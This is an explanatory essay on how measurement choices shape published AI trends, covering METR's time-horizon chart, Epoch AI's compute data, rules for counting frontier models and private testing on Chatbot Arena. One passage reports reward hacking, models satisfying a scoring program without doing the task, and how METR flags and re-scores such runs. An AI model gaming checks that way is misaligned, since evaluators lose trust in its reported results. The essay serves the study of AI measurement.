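# Choices Behind the Data on Past AI Progress

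## What is an observed AI trend, and where do choices enter it?

An observed trend in artificial intelligence (AI) is a line that researchers fit to measurements of past AI systems, before anyone extends it into the future. Forecasters and governments rely on such lines as the record of how fast AI has advanced. Most of them come from four series of measurements:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Outsiders often have to estimate it. The research organization Epoch AI maintains the main collection, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) covers more than two thousand models.
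- A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Research groups usually write the benchmarks, and developers and outside testers run models on them. During 2025, for example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.
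- A capability index is a single score for each model, estimated statistically from many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, also from Epoch AI.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produces this series. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure.

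METR's time-horizon chart gets the most attention. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, describes it as an industry-wide obsession. METR also documents its procedure in unusual detail, which makes the chart a good example of where choices enter a trend.

### Log scales and doubling times

Charts of compute and time horizons usually have a logarithmic vertical axis. Equal distances on such an axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 10 minutes is as tall as the step from 10 minutes to 100. A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate bends ever more steeply upward on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic one it makes a straight line, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time. If the quantity doubles every d months, then

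growth per year = 2^(12/d)

METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 7 months for the time horizon from 2019 to 2025, which means growth of about 3.3 times a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months would mean about 10 times a year. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. After two years, the time horizon would have grown about 11-fold at the slower pace and about 100-fold at the faster one. The same formula converts yearly growth into a doubling time. Training compute that grows 4 to 5 times a year, for example, doubles every five to six months.

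Benchmark percentages fit this scheme badly. A score cannot pass 100%, and no test-taker can keep doubling toward a ceiling.

### From a release to a point on the chart

METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Estimating that number and using it to identify a trend required a series of decisions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes most of them.

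The first choice is how to define the quantity being measured. METR's headline figure is the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's finding that GPT-5's horizon on the same tasks was only 25 minutes at 80% success, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. A 99% horizon might interest a business more, but METR does not report one because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

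Another choice is which models to include. METR tries to cover notable releases, prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risk, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. It warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, for example, were missing after the chart's May 2026 update. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limited its *Frontier AI Trends Report* to language models released between 2022 and October 2025 that it judged to be at the frontier and likely to see high-stakes use.

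The choice of tasks probably matters most for how high the trend line sits. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) noted that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through a screen. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

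METR also assigns each task a length. It pays professionals to attempt the task, typically about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026, and used an expert's estimate for each of those instead.

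The test requires a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. METR picks one after trials on a small practice set, adjusts it to remove spurious failures, and then runs the model six independent times on each task. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens (the units of text a model processes). A different scaffold or higher limits could give the same model a different score.

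A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspect runs, staff flag more by hand, and several reviewers then decide which to re-score. The rule they follow affects the data point, but readers of the chart see only the result.

To combine the scores, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating a model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. This step involves judgment and can also contain mistakes. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularization, the part of a fit that restrains extreme estimates, which changed its published measurements.

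The last choice is which curve to fit to the points. METR uses an exponential, which it found fit the models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a curve that levels off because it saw no sign of slowing. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it did not re-measure the models from before 2023, so its comparison over the whole period combines new estimates for later models with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined series gave the same doubling time as the original, 196 days.

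The measured trend also depends on the period chosen. Bengio and colleagues, who lead the International AI Safety Report, told policymakers that the longest horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. If GPT-5's figure is the endpoint, those two points imply a doubling time of about four months, compared with seven months for the long-run trend.

The other series involve fewer or different steps. Measuring training compute requires no tasks or scaffold, so the series depends more on which models are admitted. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, and keeps a separate list of every model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. A capability index adds a second round of combining, because someone has to put many different benchmarks on one scale.

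### Measurement, processing and projection

Arguments about these charts often mix claims that need different kinds of evidence. A raw measurement is what happened in the test. For example, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone with access to the runs can check this.

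Researchers choose how to turn such outcomes into a published number. METR, for instance, leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026) took those failures into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, and got time horizons 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. So this choice affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle much more than estimates of how fast that length has grown.

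A projection assumption extends the trend line past the last measurement. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, started from a model with a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026 and concluded that, if the trend continued, AI would reach tasks that take a human a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. These dates fit a seven-month doubling time if a week means 168 hours. With a 40-hour working week, which seems closer to how METR times people, the same trend reaches week-long tasks in early 2027. Both dates rest on the same past data, which can't settle whether the trend will continue.

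### The claim that everyone shares the record

A common view is that the parties to the debate over AI's future accept the same past data and differ only on what follows from it. The usual examples appeared in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, progress accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI's effects will build up gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did.

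There is decent evidence for the claim. Authors from both camps wrote a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, after a two-day workshop in July 2025. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Both camps expected models to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The *AI 2027* team replied to the rival essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, where it said its biggest disagreement was about the future. The team expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise treat the dispute as one between worldviews, where middle ground is hard to find.

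The joint essay also contains a disagreement that fits the claim less well. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the ability people take them to measure. A model could beat every human at a software benchmark and still be unable to do a software engineer's job. The *AI 2027* side accepts that scores differ from real-world usefulness, but thinks the gap is smaller. It regards two test suites, RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated, and METR draws many of its time-horizon tasks from those suites. The two sides can agree on every plotted number and still disagree about what the numbers measure, which is a disagreement about the past.

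*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further than other critics, comparing the charts with data that OpenAI and Google published on research work inside the companies. At 80% success, the time horizons Naam inferred from benchmark results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons instead of using METR's own measurements of the models, and because the companies' tasks are messier than METR's. Both sets of figures could be right about their own tasks. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of work in general, but it does little to show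 that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

The strongest version of the shared-record idea comes from climate science. In 1958, Charles Keeling began recording carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and the record became known as the Keeling Curve. *Building technology to drive AI governance* (Steinhardt, 2026) credited such monitoring with laying the foundation of modern climate policy, and proposed that METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's compute series could guide AI strategy in a similar way. Steinhardt noted that the right quantity to track is less obvious for AI, whereas carbon dioxide was a natural choice because scientists understood how emissions cause warming.

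Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the height of a point on the Keeling Curve is a direct measurement of a physical quantity, while the height of a point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate that can change under a different reasonable model of the same test results. When they refitted METR's data, the new estimates for some models fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. Those intervals can themselves be very wide. As Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The spacing of the axis is also open to question. In Nguyen and Fithian's refit, tasks that take a human anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours,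 although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on the chart.

They did not dispute the growth itself. METR's method and theirs both estimate a model's time horizon without using its release date, so neither builds in the rise over time.

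## Which models count as frontier?

Most charts of AI progress show frontier models, loosely the most advanced models at the time of their release. To fit a trend, researchers need a rule for which models count, and the rules in use select different models. Some are based on training compute, others on test scores, citations or the developer's own branding. A trend can steepen because the leading models grow faster or because the rule includes a different mix of models.

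### The rules in use

The most common rule counts a model as frontier if it was among the largest few by training compute when it was released. In July 2026 Epoch AI still set the cutoff at the top 10, but by October it had narrowed it to the top 5. A model keeps its status after larger ones overtake it, so the list gets longer every year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used the top-10 rule to study training costs, and found that the cost of training a frontier model had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016.

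Epoch AI also keeps a wider list of "notable" models, which many studies use as their raw data. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs to meet only one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark
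- historical significance on a par with the other criteria
- a judgment by Epoch AI's staff that the model is at least as notable as the rest

A notable model can be tiny. The list of notable models includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, because of its historical importance.

The criteria have changed over time. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in early 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost criterion. The threshold was 5,000 by June 2026, although Epoch AI's main data page still gave 1,000 in November and Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't list the increase. Citations take years to build up, so few recent models can pass 5,000. More of them now have to qualify through cost, users or benchmark results, which favor large models. I expect this to steepen the trend among notable models somewhat.

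The cost threshold is designed to rise with the cost of the most expensive model. It is $1 million or 1% of that model's cost, whichever is greater, so it began to rise once that cost passed $100 million.

Other rules are simpler to state:

- A fixed threshold admits every model above a set amount of compute. Epoch AI calls models above 10^23 FLOP "large-scale". The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, used 10^26.
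- A relative threshold admits models within some distance of the largest training run to date, usually a factor of ten.
- A record rule admits only models that beat every earlier one. Poleg, in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, plots training compute this way, using Epoch AI's data.
- A flagship rule follows a named product line, such as OpenAI's GPT models.
- A capability rule ignores compute and takes the model with the highest score available on a given date.

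### A worked example

Suppose that two models come out each year, the larger one first, with these amounts of training compute in arbitrary units:

| Year | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |

Under the record rule, only the larger models count. They grow from 1 to 10 in two years, a factor of √10, or about 3.2, per year.

A top-2 rule counts all six models. The geometric mean of each year's pair (the square root of their product, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic axis) rises from 0.55 to 3.2 to 8.9, growing 4.0 times a year. This is faster than the growth of the larger model alone because the smaller model was catching up, growing 27-fold while the larger one grew tenfold. A rule that admits every model within a factor of ten of the largest gives the same answer here, since all six qualify.

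A fixed threshold of 1 unit excludes the 0.3-unit model in year 0 but includes the smaller models in years 1 and 2. The yearly mean therefore starts at the leader's value of 1 but ends below the leader's value, at 8.9, because it now includes the runner-up. The resulting growth rate is 3.0 times a year, lower than under either of the other rules.

Release order also affects the record trend. If the smaller model had come out first in years 1 and 2, it would have set a record each time, and that trend would have dropped to 3.0 as well. The rules can give different trends because one measures the growth of the leader, another the growth of a leading group, and the third the growth of whichever models are above a threshold.

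### How fast has frontier compute grown?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), or doubled every 5.2 months. The figure refers to the top 5 models.

The best test of this figure against other subsets comes from Epoch AI, which fitted trends to several groups of models released up to May 2024. The table compares those results with the current figure. The doubling times are calculated from the growth rates.

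| Models counted | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Top 10, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) | 7.0 months |
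| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models | five models | 10.9× (4.0 to 62.6) | 3.5 months |
| Top 5 language models (current figure) | since 2020 | 5× (4 to 6) | 5.2 months |

Compounded over five years, growth of 4.2 times a year multiplies compute by about 1,300, and growth of 9.5 times a year multiplies it by about 77,000.

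The 9.5 figure is a real case of the smaller model catching up. Language models started out far below the largest AI systems and reached the overall frontier around 2020. After that, the ten largest language models grew by a factor of about 5 a year, much like the rest of the frontier. Using 9.5 as the frontier's growth rate would mix the frontier's own growth with the extra growth that came from language models catching up.

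The flagship figure rests on only five models, and its interval is so wide that it rules out few growth rates. When Epoch AI widened the group to all models that had ranked among OpenAI's ten largest, the growth estimate fell to 5.3 times a year.

Two unusual models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, can also change the estimated trend. These Go-playing systems used far more training compute than other models of their time, most of it on simulated games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterward, because the later part of the trend starts from a higher point. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate, which raised the recent growth rate from 3.3 to 4.2. That seems right for a trend about general-purpose models, but it is a judgment about what kind of AI the trend describes.

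By contrast, the exact size of the leading group makes little difference. Epoch AI found growth of between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year since 2010 for every group size from the top 5 to the top 20. In a separate analysis of models since 2018, it found growth of 4.2 times a year for the top 10, and no statistically significant difference for the top 5 or top 15. The switch from 10 to 5 in 2026 therefore probably barely changed the headline figure. An older Epoch AI definition made a larger difference, giving 3.7 times a year instead of 5.3 on the same data. It counted models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on a logarithmic scale, within a two-year window.

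Record-setting models offer a rough check. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train. At growth of 4 to 5 times a year, the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, would have taken 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2×10^25. Later records rose unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6×10^26 FLOP, which implies growth of about 4.7 times a year since GPT-3. Grok 4 came out five months later with only slightly more, about 5×10^26, and the implied rate fell to 4.3. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, so a chart showing only records would have been flat for more than a year, possibly just because developers did not disclose larger runs.

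Under most reasonable rules for which models count as frontier, growth since about 2018 is 4 to 5 times a year for the largest general-purpose models. The figures near 10 describe either a period when language models were catching up or a handful of products.

### China and the rest of the world

Comparing countries also requires deciding whether they share one frontier. Epoch AI gave China and the rest of the world a separate rolling top 10 each, then kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018. A single worldwide top 10 would have included Chinese models only when they rivaled the largest in the world, so it would have shown little about how Chinese developers were scaling. For a similar reason, Epoch AI dropped the notability requirement, which Chinese models had been less likely to meet.

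Using data from January 2025, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 2.9 times a year in China since late 2021, against 4.8 times elsewhere. Counting only the largest model in each group narrowed the difference, to 3.1 times against 4.2. A different rule for choosing the trend line narrowed it further, to 3.5 times against 4.3.

The rest of the world scaled faster than China in every version, but how much faster is a lot less certain. The first pair of numbers implies that its lead in compute widened by about 66% a year, the second by 35% and the third by 23%. The choice also affects the estimate of how far behind China was. Chinese models would have needed about two years to reach the rest of the world's January 2025 level if their compute grew 2.9 times a year, and about a year and a half if it grew 3.5 times.

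### Counting models above a line

Fixed and relative thresholds differ most when counting frontier models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts notable models both ways. The number above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 in 2020 to 54 in 2023, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run went from 7 to 19, then fell to 16 and 11. Frontier AI appears to have spread enormously over those three years only under the fixed threshold.

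Their forecast extends the contrast. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The results for the end of 2028 were:

- above 10^25 FLOP, a median of 165 models, with a 90% range of 103 to 306
- above 10^26 FLOP, a median of 81 models, with a 90% range of 45 to 148

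The median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stayed at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% ranges for individual years went as low as 6 and as high as 35.

The absolute counts depend on assumptions about future compute, which historical data can't confirm. The observed counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within the model's 90% ranges, but this is a fairly weak test because data from those years helped set the model's parameters. The contrast between the two kinds of threshold is better supported, because as long as the largest runs keep growing, any fixed threshold will fall further behind them and more AI models will exceed it.

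Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, only 156 counted as notable, so a count of notable models can easily miss half of those above an old, low threshold. The notability filter matters less near the frontier, where almost every model is famous or expensive.

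When outsiders have to estimate a model's training compute, they can't always tell whether it meets a legal threshold, even a precise one. Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not rule out.

### Compute leaders and capability leaders

Training compute measures the amount of computation used to train a model, while a capability index measures how well the model performs. The two usually rise together, but better algorithms, better data or more computing time per answer can raise a model's scores without a larger training run. A large training run can also produce a model with narrow abilities. The AlphaGo systems are an extreme case, since they led the world in training compute but could only play board games.

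Two models from the startup Inflection AI suggest that ranking models by training compute can give a different order than ranking them by benchmark performance. The company reported that Inflection-2 took 1.0×10^25 FLOP and that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, Inflection-2.5 took 8.4×10^24 FLOP, about 16% less than Inflection-2, yet it did better across a range of benchmarks. This is only weak evidence, because the difference in compute is small compared with the uncertainty about GPT-4's compute.

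Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as its predecessor, because it performed better, and entered 1.0×10^25. Epoch AI has also estimated the compute of several undisclosed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, such estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it means that a model's place on the compute frontier depends partly on its capability. Those entries can't be used as evidence that more compute brings higher scores.

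Some highly capable models can be missing from a chart of training compute because they have no compute estimate. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it gave no estimate for either. Both are reasoning models, which spend extra computing time on each answer, so their scores don't reliably indicate how much compute was used in training.

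*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026; first released in May, revised in September) measures how outdated the models in academic studies are against a capability frontier. It defines the frontier as the publicly available model that had the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score on the date of the test. In 12,668 papers, the median gap between the best model tested and the frontier was 10.45 index points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

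Gringras and Salahshoor then replaced the index with two other scales, Chatbot Arena's ratings, which are based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and the Artificial Analysis intelligence index. The gap and its growth stayed positive on all of them. The size of the gap was much less stable, mainly because fewer than one in five papers with readable full text stated when the tests took place. For the rest, they assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a one-year delay, because the frontier was weaker at earlier test dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was 3.52. That is probably the better guide to how far behind a careful study was, though papers that report their dates may not be typical.

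To measure how often researchers tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, Gringras and Salahshoor compared models released within 90 days of each other. The median difference was 12.63 points. Most of the comparisons paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose release dates in the data were exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes that pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points. Both medians had to be positive because the comparison included only papers for which a stronger model from the same family existed.

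### Which definition suits which question

A top-5 or top-10 rule within one kind of AI is the best default for measuring how fast leading developers scale up training. It includes enough models to give a stable trend, and the result barely depends on the cutoff. Counting only record-setting models is better for tracking the largest amount of compute anyone has put into one model, but it leaves few data points with long gaps between them.

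A regulator who wants to know how many models a law will cover needs to apply the law's own threshold to all models, not just the notable ones. That count is a poor measure of how many developers are keeping up with the leaders. A relative threshold works better for this purpose, provided that developers are counted as well as models, since one company can release several models.

Claims about what AI could do at a given time need a capability frontier, with the scale and the date stated. The best model may be too expensive for most users, and Gringras and Salahshoor planned a second frontier limited to models that cost at most ten times as much as the cheapest basic ones. They could not build it because they lacked past prices for each model.

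Notable models are a good choice for studying the history of the whole field, including the small systems that introduced important ideas, while flagship releases are better suited to the history of one company. When a product line has only a few models, listing them is usually more informative than fitting a growth rate.

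## Which releases enter the data, and which score stands for each?

A rule for picking frontier models can only be applied to models that somebody has released, measured and entered into a dataset. Some of the most capable models are missing from public data for months. Others have a dozen scores, and whoever draws the trend has to choose one.

### Models missing from the record

Developers use their newest models internally before they sell them, and public data usually leaves that period out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements for public models only.

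METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers who chart AI progress therefore can't include the redacted evidence, though they can still consider METR's judgment.

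Staged releases make it less clear when a model becomes public. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went to "a limited set of organizations" on launch day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A delay of a few days doesn't affect a trend, but half a year in which only selected customers can use a model could. Some data sources would exclude such a model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena, requires models to be available to the general public worldwide or due out within two weeks.

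Evaluators also skip models that anyone can use. METR gives limited capacity as its main reason, and it prioritizes models that matter for risk assessments. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because some of the roughly 1,000 runs fail and need restarting, and people have to review suspected cheating. For an open model, METR must also find a hosting company that runs it correctly and won't retain the private test tasks. A model that isn't yet public needs special access controls, and METR publishes its result only after the release.

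The forum post *How to game the METR plot* says that METR adds models only when it expects them to push the frontier. That would bias the chart toward steady growth, since disappointing models would never appear. METR's update log doesn't fit this description well. In 2025, METR added several DeepSeek and Qwen models, as well as gpt-oss-120b, an open model that went onto the chart the same day as the much stronger GPT-5.

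If a skipped model would have set a record, the chart shows that level of ability too late, on the date of the next measured model that reaches it. Skipping a model that would have trailed the leaders doesn't change a line through the records, but it makes the average of all measured models too high.

### Compute that developers do not disclose

Many developers no longer say how much compute they used, so Epoch AI estimates it. When the size of a model and its training data are known, a standard approximation for language models is

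training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2×10^23 FLOP. Another approach starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

For instance, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5×10^25 operations. At 30%, they would perform 2.6×10^25. Outsiders often have to guess this percentage, and sometimes the number of chips too. When neither approach works, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores, with a typical error of a factor of 2.2.

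Epoch AI labels its entries confident, likely or speculative. Someone fitting a trend can drop the speculative ones, but these probably include many of the newest and largest models, whose developers disclose the least. Epoch AI also updates its downloadable file daily, so two people who fit the same trend a few months apart may use different estimates for the same older models.

A single bad estimate has a limited effect on a long trend. Suppose compute really grew 4.5 times a year for four years, and someone calculates growth from only the first and last models. If the estimate for the last model is too high by a factor of 2.2, growth appears to be 5.5 times a year. If it is too low by the same factor, growth appears to be 3.7 times a year. A growth rate fitted to dozens of models would change much less.

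Errors that all point the same way are more worrying. If developers stop disclosing their largest training runs and nobody estimates them, smaller models take their places in the top 10 and growth in training compute seems to slow. Estimates based on benchmark scores can err in the other direction, because better training methods raise scores without using more compute. Unless the estimator corrects for this, the newest models will seem to have used more compute than they did.

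### Dating a model by its release

Charts usually place a model at its public release date, although its developer had it earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card says that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the public got it seven months later.

A constant delay shifts the trend to the right without changing its slope, so the chart understates what the best existing model can do on any given day. With a delay of six months and a doubling time of seven months, the best unreleased model would have a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as the best public one. If the doubling time were 3.6 months, its horizon would be 3.2 times as long.

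A changing delay also bends the trend. Suppose that time horizons double every seven months inside the laboratories, and compare two models that finished training 36 months apart:

| Delay before release | Time between the two releases | Doubling time on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 36 months | 7.0 months |
| grows from 2 to 8 months | 42 months | 8.2 months |
| shrinks from 8 to 2 months | 30 months | 5.8 months |

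If developers begin to hold models back for longer safety tests, data based on release dates will show a slowdown even if research has not slowed. If competition pushes them to release sooner, progress will appear faster. A six-month change in this delay would distort the doubling time far more when measured over a single year than over several. Using training dates would remove the problem, but developers rarely publish them.

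### Private tests before a public score

A developer can also test several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Chatbot Arena let companies do this under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using data on about 2 million head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta tested 27 private models between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta's total rises to 43 if the site's separate leaderboard for vision models is included. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

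Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They started the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of those models to users less often than competing models.

Private testing raises scores partly through luck. Every rating contains some random error because it depends on a limited number of votes. If a company submits N identical copies of a model and keeps only the highest rating, the expected result is above the model's true rating:

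E[max(r₁, …, r_N)] > E[r]

Here r is the rating of one copy. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is about 1.5σ for 10 copies, 2.0σ for 27 and 2.2σ for 50.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received 1,069 and 1,052 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. On this scale, a model 17 points ahead of another should win about 52% of their comparisons, and a model 38 points ahead should win about 55%. Small differences in quality can therefore move a model several places.

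The paper also reports simulations of larger numbers of private tests, but its two descriptions of the result conflict. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, disputed this finding in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

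That last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because picking the highest of several noisy ratings lets luck inflate the score. The confidence intervals help show how much luck could add. They were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 11 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then gain about 21 points on average. That gain is well short of 100 points, and new votes would gradually remove it.

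If a company tests 27 versions and releases the one users like best, fresh votes don't remove gains that come from real differences between the versions. LMArena considers this kind of selection good because it helps developers find their best model. But it's a problem for anyone using the ratings to track general ability if the winning version mainly has a more likable style. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry turned out to be a version customized to optimize for human preference, according to an LMArena statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena then said it would add the downloadable version too.

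LMArena first responded to the study by saying that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of models, release the winner and leave the other scores unpublished. Pre-release testing was common enough for this to matter. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

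Part of the dispute was over what counts as an open model. LMArena complained that the study put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true share was 40.9%. The study's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. The study lists another 29.7% as open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret. The two categories together come close to LMArena's figure.

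Another disagreement was about training on data from the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how real users would vote. The experiment does show that the data helps on questions of this kind, but not how many leaderboard points a company would gain.

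The leaderboard adopted some of the study's recommendations. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost disappeared from voting without an announcement, and only 47 that were officially retired. LMArena had also promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under the policy Arena later adopted, the score of every model tested anonymously before release is preliminary until "enough" new votes arrive, but the policy doesn't specify a number.

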